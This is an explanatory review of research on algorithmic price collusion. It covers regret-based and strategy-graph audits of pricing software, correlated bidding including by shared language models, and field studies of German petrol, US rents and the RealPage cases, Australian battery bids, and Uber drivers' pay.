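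From the transcript the regulator estimates the seller's *calibrated regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of one unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity that would have sold in that round at price p. The symbol σ stands for a replacement rule, such as "charge 8 whenever you charged 10". The formula compares the profit under the best such rule with the actual profit.

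Low regret indicates competition because a competing seller has already taken the gains that the formula measures. Hartline and colleagues give an example with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in which competing sellers charge 0.50 and 0.55 and colluding ones charge 0.60 and 0.66. If the second seller charges 0.66, the first earns 0.171 per round at 0.60 but would earn 0.177 at 0.52. A colluding seller gives up that difference because it expects its competitor to retaliate. The formula holds competitors' prices fixed in each round, so it counts the difference as regret even when the seller kept its price high to avoid retaliation.

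The regulator has to audit every seller, because a single seller with low regret may just be responding well to high prices that another seller maintains. If all sellers have low regret, none can gain by switching away from the prices it uses, and together they cannot hold prices above the competitive range.

"Calibrated" means that the audit considers replacing each price separately. A hotel may charge more on weekdays because business travellers fill its rooms, and the audit allows this as long as both prices are good ones. A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass this weaker test. In their example, one seller can recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much, and charges them 0.30 while charging everyone else the collusive price of 0.66. No single price would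 earn more, so the simpler measure shows no regret. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise the seller's profit, and the calibrated measure detects this.

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 sells 40 units per round at a price of 10, for a profit of (10 − 2) × 40 = 320. Sales at trial prices imply that it would sell 90 units at 8, for a profit of (8 − 2) × 90 = 540. Its regret is 540 − 320 = 220 per round. An independent competitor would have noticed that the lower price was more profitable and switched.

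The figure of 90 has to come from rounds in which the seller charged 8. Pricing records contain no sales at prices that nobody charged, just as claim logs contain nothing about cases that nobody submitted. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the software to give every price some chance of being charged in every round, which builds a small experiment into the record. The regulator divides each quantity sold by the probability that the software would charge that price in that round. If the software charges 8 in one round in twenty and sells 90 units each time, that round counts as 90/0.05 = 1,800 and the other nineteen count as zero, so the average is 90. Weighting by the probabilities also prevents bias when the software charges 8 mostly on busy days.

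Experimenting costs the seller money. With ten possible prices, each given a 1 per cent chance of being tried, the seller would set its price at random in one round in ten. The regulator also needs a great deal of data, because rare trials make the estimates noisy and she adds a margin for error before comparing regret with her threshold. For those ten prices, a regret threshold of 1 per cent of the highest price and 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula gives about 170 billion rounds. Fewer may be enough, because the formula covers the worst case, but this number restricts the formal guarantee to online markets with enormous numbers of sales.

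*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the seller try every price. The regulator assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it did try. Since buyers rarely buy more when the price rises, this is the most it could have sold. In the example, a seller who has never charged 9 is assumed to sell 90 units at that price, for a profit of 630 and a regret of 310. The rule has little effect on a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00, but a seller who leaves wide gaps between its trial prices will probably fail. If prices change slowly, the regulator also doesn't need the software's stated probabilities, because it can estimate them from how often each price appeared over a period.

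A seller can fail the audit without colluding because, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), it identifies sellers whose software makes statistical mistakes as well as those whose software has learned a collusive strategy. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good pricing software is readily available and sellers have no business reason to use anything worse. Under current American law, though, sellers who arrive at high prices without an agreement generally break no rule. Regulators could therefore use the audit only as a screen unless lawmakers made passing it compulsory.

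### How an overstated cost hides a high price

The regulator seldom knows what a unit costs the seller. In Hartline and colleagues' test, she sets a range of plausible costs and judges the seller by the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. This protects honest sellers whose costs are higher than she thinks, but it creates a loophole.

If the seller in the example claims a cost of c, the audit compares a profit of (8 − c) × 90 with one of (10 − c) × 40. The regret is the difference, 320 − 50c. It is 220 at the true cost of 2 but falls to zero at a cost of 6.4, so any claim of 6.4 or more passes. A seller with a high unit cost gains little from selling more units, so a price of 10 looks sensible.

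Trials at higher prices limit how far the seller can exaggerate its cost. If 25 units would sell at 12, a seller whose true cost exceeded about 6.67 would earn more at 12 than at 10. Only claims between 6.4 and 6.67 would then pass, and the regulator could check those against the seller's invoices.

A seller can benefit from this loophole without lying. In a million-round simulation by Hartline and colleagues (2025), two Q-learning programs given their correct costs, 0.1 and 0.2, usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 that competition would produce. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who allowed costs up to 0.3 would pass this seller. This comparison leaves out the formal margin for error, which after a million rounds would have been far larger than either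 estimate.

The result is due to the demand in that market. If a competitor charges 0.65, a seller whose unit cost is about 0.26 makes the most profit by charging 0.60. The program's prices were the same as those of an honest seller with higher costs, so no further study of the same pricing record could have told the two apart.

The remedy is to get the seller's cost from another source. Hartline and colleagues suggest combining the audit, which they see as a fixed rule that applies to everyone, with an investigation of what costs are reasonable in the particular market. American competition lawyers call the first approach a *per se* rule and the second the rule of reason. Pricing software companies could also be required to log the cost each seller enters. This would expose a seller who entered one cost in the software and reported another to the regulator, but not one who gave the same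 false figure in both places.

### Bids that look competitive one at a time

Even a regulator who knows every cost can miss collusion if she examines each seller separately. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each submit bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the highest bid averages 2/3. If they always submit the same bid, it averages 1/2, because the second bid is never higher than the first. Matching bids therefore reduce the auction's revenue by a quarter, yet each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases.

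A test that uses one bidder's record therefore flags colluding bidders exactly as often as honest ones. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, its power is also 5 per cent, and a flag leaves the odds of collusion unchanged. More data does not help, because colluding and honest records follow the same distribution however many bids they contain. Taking turns to bid high would be a mistake for the colluders, because if one always bid high when the other bid low, the highest bid would average 3/4, more than under honest competition.

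Real bids vary for reasons an observer can see, such as the value of the item. Colluders need to coordinate only the part of their bids that public information does not explain. They could do this without exchanging messages during the auctions by feeding the public details of each auction and a shared secret key into the same formula. Two companies that use the same language model might coordinate unintentionally, because it could respond to the same details in the same way for both.

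The result depends on the shared influence being independent from one auction to the next. If it persists, each bidder's record shows runs of high and low bids. Xu and colleagues found that a shared signal with a persistence of 0.5 produced a correlation of 0.40 between a bidder's successive bids, which a test on one bidder's record can detect. Coordination also doesn't always benefit the bidders. Against an outsider who always bid 0.9, two coordinated bidders lowered the auctioneer's revenue but earned less themselves, because they won less often. When the outsiders' bids varied too, coordination increased the bidders' earnings in every case the researchers simulated.

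The audit of calibrated regret examines one seller at a time, so it may also miss this conduct. Coordinated bidders have regret because they could earn more by departing from the scheme. But in the simulations they had no more regret than honest bidders whose bids contained random errors, so a threshold lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluders. Xu and colleagues have not proved this result in general, and it holds only if the unexplained variation in honest bids is error. If the variation reflects private knowledge, such as a bidder's own costs, the honest bidders would have little regret and the audit might still separate the two groups.

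Xu and colleagues ran an auction experiment with twenty language models from nineteen developers to test whether shared models produce coordinated bids. They deployed each model under three different prompts, as if three companies had bought it, and removed from the bids everything that the visible features of each order could explain. The remaining parts of the bids had an average correlation of 0.053 between two deployments of the same model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between different models.

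The average effect is real but small. If two bidders' bids follow a normal distribution, the average correlation of 0.053 removes less than 3 per cent of what the auctioneer gains from having a second bidder. The correlation also varies widely between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17. It fell at higher *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the models' output is. The main result comes from a temperature of 0.3, and the confidence interval included zero at the other four settings. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a higher temperature. This would cost little but would make each company's bids more erratic.

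### Comparing bidders and counting decision-makers

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a test that compared bidders' records for correlation between pairs reliably detected the coordination once it had enough data. But the simulations assumed that honest bidders act independently, which may not be true in real markets.

Xu and colleagues measured this in the auctions of Ethereum, a public blockchain. Firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added to the chain. The data covered 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders. After the researchers removed pairs of builders that appeared to have the same operator, 5 per cent of the remaining pairs had correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which might share equipment, lowered that threshold to 0.50. A screen with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would have to ignore any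 correlation below such a threshold.

Collecting more data would not solve the problem. When the researchers increased the number of auctions thirtyfold for a fixed set of 55 pairs, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the correlation exceeded by the top 5 per cent of pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. The bids really were correlated, and more auctions only made the estimates of that correlation more precise. The researchers estimated that a group of five colluding builders could take 4.6 per cent of the revenue while staying below the 0.50 level.

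These figures depend on an unverified baseline. The researchers treated every pair they could not attribute to a single operator as harmless, so any existing collusion would have raised the baseline that a screen has to tolerate. The builders also do not use language models. The experiment shows that shared models can produce weak coordination, and the Ethereum data show that strong coordination can go unnoticed in a real market, but no one has yet observed the two together.

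The five most strongly coordinated pairs in the data were legal, because one operator ran both identities in each pair. Their correlations reached 0.992, and the paired identities almost never outbid each other. A screen for collusion would have flagged these pairs first. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell such operators from conspirators.

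The usual measure of market concentration is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. A market with ten equal firms has an HHI of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a monopoly has an HHI of 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. Xu and colleagues calculated an HHI of 0.0655 for 40 bidding identities, based on each identity's share of leading bids on one day. This is equivalent to about 15 equal firms. Grouping the identities by known operator raised the HHI to 0.2277, or about 4.4 equal firms. Adding groups inferred from similar bidding raised it to 0.2782, or about 3.6 equal firms.

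The known operators account for most of this change, and the inferred groups are less reliable. Correlation between bids distinguished pairs with the same operator from other pairs with a score of 0.951, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the known pairs came from only six operators, and the confidence interval is 0.754 to 0.993. At one setting, the method split one operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels list separately. Builders that never win an auction have no labels, so their groupings can't be checked this way.

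Counting decision-makers can reveal that a market is more concentrated than it looks, which helps a regulator assess a merger or decide where to investigate, but it cannot show that anyone was harmed. It also does not settle how to count companies that share a language model. Two identities that almost never outbid each other can reasonably be counted as one bidder, but a correlation of 0.053 is much too weak to justify doing the same for two companies that share a model.

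### Querying the pricing policy

If two sellers have charged the same high price for a year, their pricing record does not show how either would respond if the other cut its price, although that response may be what keeps the price high. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose testing the pricing software directly. Their audit requires a frozen copy of each seller's pricing policy, which the regulator can query in every situation that the policy distinguishes. The regulator also has to know what information the policy uses and how far back that information goes, but does not need the code, the training data, the sellers' costs or any estimate of demand.

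The regulator uses the answers to draw a *strategy graph*. If each of two sellers can charge a low, medium or high price and remembers only the last period, there are nine possible pairs of prices. An arrow runs from each pair to the pair that the sellers would charge next under their policies. In a competitive example, all nine arrows lead to the pair of low prices, and prices stay there. In a collusive example, the pair of high prices leads to itself. Seven other pairs lead to the pair of low prices, which then leads back to the high ones. The low prices are a temporary punishment that the sellers must go through before they can return to the high price.

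Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this difference in two ways. *Maximum betweenness* counts how many situations lead back to the resting point through a single intermediate situation, including that intermediate situation. It is 8 in the collusive example and 1 in the competitive one. *Attractor in-degree* counts how many situations lead directly to the resting point, including the resting point. It is 2 in the collusive example and 9 in the competitive one. Neither calculation uses the level of the prices.

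The researchers tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning policies trained with different weights on future profit. The collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness and −0.67 with attractor in-degree. The researchers then re-paired policies that had trained with different partners. Collusion mostly broke down, with the average index falling from 0.65 to 0.14, and the measures changed as expected. Across the original and re-paired policies together, the correlations were 0.69 and −0.60. The measures therefore reflect more than the weight the policies place on future profit.

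A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. The researchers do not propose a threshold, so the audit has no known false-positive rate or power. A bottleneck in the graph could also come from an operating constraint, or from an arbitrary response to a situation that was rare in the policy's training.

The measures also miss sellers who punish a price cut by staying at the low price forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Most situations in such a graph lead to the low price and stay there, which looks like competition. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the researchers classed as competitive contained a hidden collusive arrangement of this type. The Q-learning programs rarely learned it, but a person writing pricing rules by hand could easily choose it.

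The number of queries grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. Two sellers with 15 prices and a one-period memory can face 225 situations, but four sellers with a two-period memory can face about 2.6 billion. The method also does not fit policies that keep learning or choose prices at random. Language models combine these difficulties, since the ones that Fish and colleagues tested saw 100 periods of history, wrote notes to themselves and could give different answers to the same prompt.

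As with other queries, the seller could submit a harmless substitute for the policy it uses, but the pricing record offers a partial check. If the policies are fixed and deterministic, each pair of prices in the record should be followed by the pair that the graph predicts. A single mismatch would show that something other than the submitted policies had set a price. A substitute that differed from the real policy only in its response to a price cut would pass this check until someone cut a price.

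## Field studies of prices, bids and pay

In a real market, unlike a simulated one, researchers also have to find out which prices an algorithm set. They have tried this with petrol prices, apartment rents, electricity bids and drivers' pay, using a different method to detect the software in each market.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices to websites and navigation apps. Regulators wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but a station's software can also use the data to track competitors' prices. According to trade publications, software that learns to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Harrington (2024) describes a product from a2i Systems as widely adopted. No public record shows which stations used such software or when they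 started.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from prices which stations had adopted automated pricing. They picked four markers: how many times a day a station changes its price, how quickly it reacts to a competitor's change, how strongly its price responds to crude oil prices, and how strongly its price responds to local weather. For each station and marker, they tested every week as a possible *structural break*, a date when the behaviour shifts and stays different. They kept the week with the highest F-statistic, which measures how large the shift is compared with ordinary variation. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks kept for at least two markers were within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified.

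Every marker has a week that best fits a break, even at a station where nothing changed. If these weeks fell at random over two years for four markers, at least two would land within four weeks of each other about 39 per cent of the time. Discarding weak breaks would lower that figure, but two breaks close together are still poor evidence of adoption on their own. The dates of the breaks are better evidence, because most fell in the summer of 2017, just when the software reached the market. The choice of markers also affects the results. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), used three markers and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters.

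Even a correct list of adopters would not be enough to identify the software's effect, because a station with a capable new manager might buy the software and also raise its margin (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that makes stations more likely to adopt but has no other connection with their margins. Their instrument was adoption by the brand's headquarters, which can train stations and subsidise their costs. They could not observe that decision either, so they used a proxy, the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

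Suppose 60 per cent of one brand's stations adopt algorithmic pricing and 10 per cent of another's do, and margins rise by 0.5 cents per litre more at the first brand. Dividing 0.5 cents by the 50-percentage-point difference in adoption (0.5) gives an estimated effect of 1 cent per litre. In the real data, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Two of the study's four researchers wrote this summary of the version that the journal accepted.

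The instrument fails if headquarters affected margins other than through the software. A brand that bought the software in 2017 might also have told its stations to stop matching discounters, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effects of both changes. In the 2020 draft, the researchers used the quality of local broadband as an alternative instrument, because most of the software needs a constant connection. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger, which is reassuring because broadband quality has no obvious link to a brand's commercial strategy.

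The published study found higher margins only at stations with competitors, which suggests that weaker competition, rather than better demand prediction, raised them. Software that predicts demand better should also help a station with no competitor nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 per cent relative to areas where none did.

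A likely reason is the speed of response. Cutting a price is profitable if it wins customers before competitors react, and a manager who checks prices twice a day can leave a rival's cut unanswered for hours. Once every local station reacts within minutes, nobody gains much by cutting first. In areas where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. In the 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all local stations had adopted. That delay fits programs that learn slowly, as the simulated ones did, better than a sudden change of strategy at headquarters.

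A change in brand strategy could still explain these results, but it would have had to raise margins only at stations whose nearby competitors had also adopted. The prices also can't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program, which could pool their data, or different programs that learned separately. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

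### Apartment rents in the United States

Makers of rent-setting software announced new customers in press releases, and a housing conference's website listed adopters from 2008 to 2011. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected such mentions by hand and matched them to annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The 2019 data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used the software. The dominant products were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the recommended rents, so a building's rent is a fair guide to what the software recommended.

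The researchers first compared adopters with other buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. Adopters charged less than the others and filled more of their apartments during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged more and filled fewer during the recovery of 2014 to 2016. Software that only tracks the market faster would produce both patterns. Coordination among landlords would also raise rents and leave more apartments empty in a recovery, so the recovery results are consistent with either explanation.

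Comparing neighbourhoods helps more. Where a larger share of buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the program only helped them track the market faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The share of buildings using the other program made no significant difference. But the pattern could also arise if a program's users in a neighbourhood faced rising costs at the same time.

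To separate the effects of costs from those of coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim ran a *conduct test*, which examines whether a firm's choices appear to serve only its own profit or its rivals' as well. They first estimated how many tenants a building in each of ten cities would lose by raising its rent, and where those tenants would go. A landlord acting alone counts every departing tenant as a loss, but landlords acting together don't lose a tenant who moves to another building in the group, so a higher rent is profitable for them.

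The two assumptions imply different costs for the same rent. An appendix to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024) quotes two elasticities from an earlier version of the study. If one building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it typically loses 4.79 per cent of its tenants. If all buildings do so, they lose 1.93 per cent. In the simplest model, the most profitable markup is the rent divided by this number:

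markup = rent / elasticity

If a landlord acting alone rents out an apartment for $1,500, the markup would be about $313 and the cost therefore $1,187. If all the landlords in the market acted as one, the same $1,500 rent would include a markup of $777 and a cost of $723.

Nobody observes the true cost of running a building, but the researchers can test the costs that each assumption implies. They use influences that change a landlord's markup but not the cost of running the building, as a rival building opening nearby might. If the costs implied by an assumption move with these influences, the assumption is probably wrong. For users of YieldStar, and for users of LRO before the takeover, the assumption that landlords maximised joint profit fitted significantly better than the assumption that each maximised its own. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users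 of the two programs. After the takeover the result was inconclusive, perhaps because RealPage kept running the two systems separately.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments using the software, that comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion. White House economists estimated $70 a month and more than $3.8 billion for 2023, as the housing advocacy group NLIHC reports in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. They used Calder-Wang and Kim's elasticities, moving from one elasticity to another as the software's local share grew, which assumes coordination instead of testing for it. Their higher estimate therefore does not independently confirm the lower one.

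Three other economists, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, think fixed capacity explains why the $25 is so small. In a PYMNTS article, they point out that a nearly full building has little room for tenants leaving a more expensive building nearby. Landlords in a tight market therefore compete less to begin with and gain less by coordinating.

The conduct test compares only two descriptions of landlords' behaviour, that they maximise joint profit or that each maximises its own, and joint profit may fit better even if both are wrong. The most important alternative explanation is shared information. RealPage's software drew on its subscribers' data, and landlords who know more about demand may set different rents even if each pursues only its own profit. Calder-Wang and three co-authors try to separate this effect from collusion in a preliminary draft circulated in January 2026 (Calder-Wang, Igami and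 colleagues, 2026, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*). Calder-Wang and Kim say they detect no act of coordination and take no view on whether the conduct was legal.

### The RealPage cases and the new laws

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024. The department and RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using confidential data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents. North Carolina's own case continued (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). Landlords have also been settling in the same federal court. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor, for example, agreed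 to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

In the renters' case, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million on 15 October 2026. The order dismisses only the claims against the settling defendants, although Strupp (2026), who quotes it in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report that draws on Bloomberg, says that 41 landlords and managers are paying and that the case against RealPage and the remaining defendants continues. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), noted when they announced the proposed deal in July that the court had not decided who was right. Defendants also settle to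 avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so these payments don't confirm the estimate of $25 a month.

States have tried to restrict rent-setting software by law. New York prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision. The court treated rent recommendations as commercial speech and called its decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The court objected that the provision covers software that uses only public data as well as software that pools private data.

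A separate New York ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026, *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law*). On 14 October the attorney general asked the court to reconsider its ruling, and RealPage has opposed the request (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). New Jersey's law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, prohibits landlords from paying for the services of a "coordinator". Under such rules, an investigator would need evidence of what the software does and whose data it uses, which rent records don't contain.

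### Battery bids in Australia

Owners of large batteries on Australia's national electricity market charge them when solar power is plentiful and sell the power in the evening. Every five minutes the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, and pays all accepted sellers in a region the price of the last offer it needed. Owners can spread a battery's capacity over ten price bands and move quantities between them until shortly before each interval. They rely on software for this and probably seldom override it. Because the operator publishes the bids, researchers can see what owners offered at prices the market never reached, which they can't do with rent records.

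Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. He linked 42 of them to software providers through investor documents, owners' public statements and known bundles of hardware and software. Tesla and Fluence, the two largest commercial providers, accounted for about two thirds of the linked capacity.

Batteries with the same provider tended to revise their bids at similar times. In July 2025 the operator began publishing more information about how much energy batteries held. After that, among batteries in the same region, the timing of revised bids had an average correlation of 0.35 for pairs with the same provider and 0.04 for pairs with different providers. This similarity doesn't show coordination, because two batteries operating independently with the same forecast would both save energy for an expected shortage.

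Eschenbaum's conduct test therefore looks for profitable sales that a battery passed up. He took unsold capacity that a battery had offered just above the market price and lowered the offer for some of it to the market price. He then *recleared* the market by rerunning the auction for that interval with only that bid changed. He used an open-source copy of the operator's program, which reproduced official prices with a median error of 5 cents per megawatt-hour (all amounts are in Australian dollars). The result shows how much more the battery would have sold, how far the price would have fallen, and what every other battery would have gained or lost.

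Selling energy now means not selling it later, perhaps at a higher price. Eschenbaum estimated the value of stored energy from the previous 90 days of market data, by time of day and market conditions, and included any loss of that value in the battery's profit. The *conduct parameter* λ is the weight that a bid appears to place on the profits of other owners' batteries with the same provider. If the battery was right to pass up the sale, then on average:

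owner's gain + λ × change in the other owners' profits ≤ 0

Suppose an extra sale would have earned the owner $100 but, by lowering the price, cost other owners who use the same software $150. An owner who cared only about its own profit (λ = 0) would have made the sale. Forgoing the sale makes sense only if 100 − 150λ is zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.67.

Eschenbaum tested 49,481 altered bids from evening hours and looked for the λ that left the least unexplained profit. His estimates were above 0.75 and mostly at 1, as if the software gave other customers' profits the same weight as the owner's. These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because extra sales nearly always hurt the other batteries. A larger λ therefore accounts for more of the missed profit whatever its cause, and the estimate tends towards 1, the highest value he allowed. Better evidence is how much λ reduces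 the unexplained profit, and whether it does so equally for batteries that don't share a provider.

He checked this with 500 placebo groups. Each replaced the other batteries that used the same software with batteries from different providers, matched on number and installed capacity. None of the 500 explained the missed sales as well as the real groups did, which would happen only about once in 500 times if the real groups were no different from the placebos. He also checked the weight that owners place on their own other batteries, which should be 1, and estimated it at about 1.

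The improvement appeared only when a provider ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity priced close to the market price, a share that excludes gas, hydro and other power plants. Above 70 per cent, too few intervals involved several owners to run the test. Eschenbaum interprets 30 per cent as a real threshold, because there were enough data below it to detect an improvement as large as the one above it. But a provider with a small share has few other customers to protect, so the same conduct would produce a smaller improvement, which the test might miss.

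Other explanations fit the data poorly. Hidden costs, such as battery wear, could make a sale less attractive. Eschenbaum divided each provider's results into four bands by its share of capacity and calculated how large such costs would have to be to explain them. In six of the eight bands, they would have to exceed $11 per megawatt-hour, the largest change in his estimates of stored energy's value when he varied the calculation. Costs of $11 would be enough in one band and $8 in another, Fluence at 30 to 40 per cent, although he writes in the paper's conclusion that every band exceeds that benchmark. Hindsight is also unlikely to explain the result. The pattern was strongest in bids that the software revised in the last fifteen minutes, when forecasts are accurate, and disappeared in bids more than an hour old.

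Shared timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the price falls, a battery loses more revenue the more it is selling, and batteries with the same software tend to act at the same time. Placebo groups matched on installed capacity may not have been selling as much as the real group. If the real group lost more from each price drop, its losses could explain the missed sales better than the placebo groups' losses do, even if the software ignored losses. Matching the placebo groups on actual sales would test this.

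To estimate the cost to consumers, Eschenbaum took the owner's most profitable alternative in each interval, multiplied the resulting fall in price by regional demand, and added up the results. The median fall was $1.28 per megawatt-hour, and the total cost was $5.5 million a year. He changed only one battery's bid at a time, so fully competitive bidding might lower prices further. But the $5.5 million also includes the cost of any missed sales that had innocent causes.

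### Uber drivers' pay

Uber used to calculate British fares from distance and time, and kept a fixed share of 20 per cent, later 25 per cent. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers no longer saw what the passenger had paid, and Uber banned them from asking.

European and British data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests this data on drivers' behalf. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Each response contained 40 to 45 files, with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp.

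After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips Uber took more than 50 per cent. Its average share stayed at 25 per cent, as Uber had claimed, but that average gives every trip equal weight, so it doesn't reflect the larger shares Uber took of more expensive fares. If Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £50 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it keeps £21 of the £60, or 35 per cent.

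Average pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver spends in the app ready to work, as an employment tribunal had ruled. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Pay fell 14 per cent by the first measure but only 3 per cent by the second, which implies that an increase in unpaid waiting caused most of the loss. The share of drivers' time that Uber counts as work dropped from about 60 to 53 per cent. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pricing system.

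Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed in the same period. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* is less careful, stating that dynamic pricing "has led to" lower earnings. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that the company disputed the findings. A comparison with cities where dynamic pricing arrived later could have controlled for some of these changes, but Uber has not published exact dates for other regions, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London.

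In Uber's data from February 2022 to February 2023, the field that had held the passenger's fare appeared to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for the year just before the change. Uber's revenue per driver hour, after paying the driver, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70, but the baseline for that comparison runs from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic.

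Changes in the data could also explain an odd result about how predictable pay was. The researchers trained models on one year's trips to predict pay in another, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, which they interpret as a sign that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience much less useful. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pricing had overturned the old patterns, these older models should have failed too. A data field whose meaning changed during 2022 might produce a score as extreme as −54.

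The 258 drivers were volunteers out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. The researchers describe them as slightly younger than average, but 58 per cent were under 40, compared with 32 per cent of all private-hire drivers in London's official figures and 52 per cent of Uber drivers in a 2019 study. Following the same people over time removes the effect of lasting differences between volunteers and other drivers. Among 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. However, the researchers used requests answered from October 2023 onwards, and a driver whose pay had just fallen had more reason to make one, so the proportion who earned less can't be extended to all drivers.

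A volunteer sample can establish facts that don't depend on who volunteered, such as that Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and that its share, once fixed, varied from trip to trip. The system caused that variation almost by definition. Estimating how many British drivers lost money would require a random sample or Uber's complete records.

### How the four studies compare

The studies with the most reliable information about who used the software are not the ones that best exclude other causes.

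| Study | How the researchers identified the system | Baseline | Main result | Rival explanation hardest to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol (Assad and colleagues) | Breaks in pricing behaviour | Areas where no station adopted | Margins up almost 40 per cent where all stations adopted | Change in brand strategy |
| Rents (Calder-Wang and Kim) | Press releases and customer lists | Rents if each landlord served only itself | $25 a month per apartment | Shared information |
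| Batteries (Eschenbaum) | Public documents on 42 of 52 batteries | Auctions rerun with altered bids | A$5.5 million a year | Shared timing of sales |
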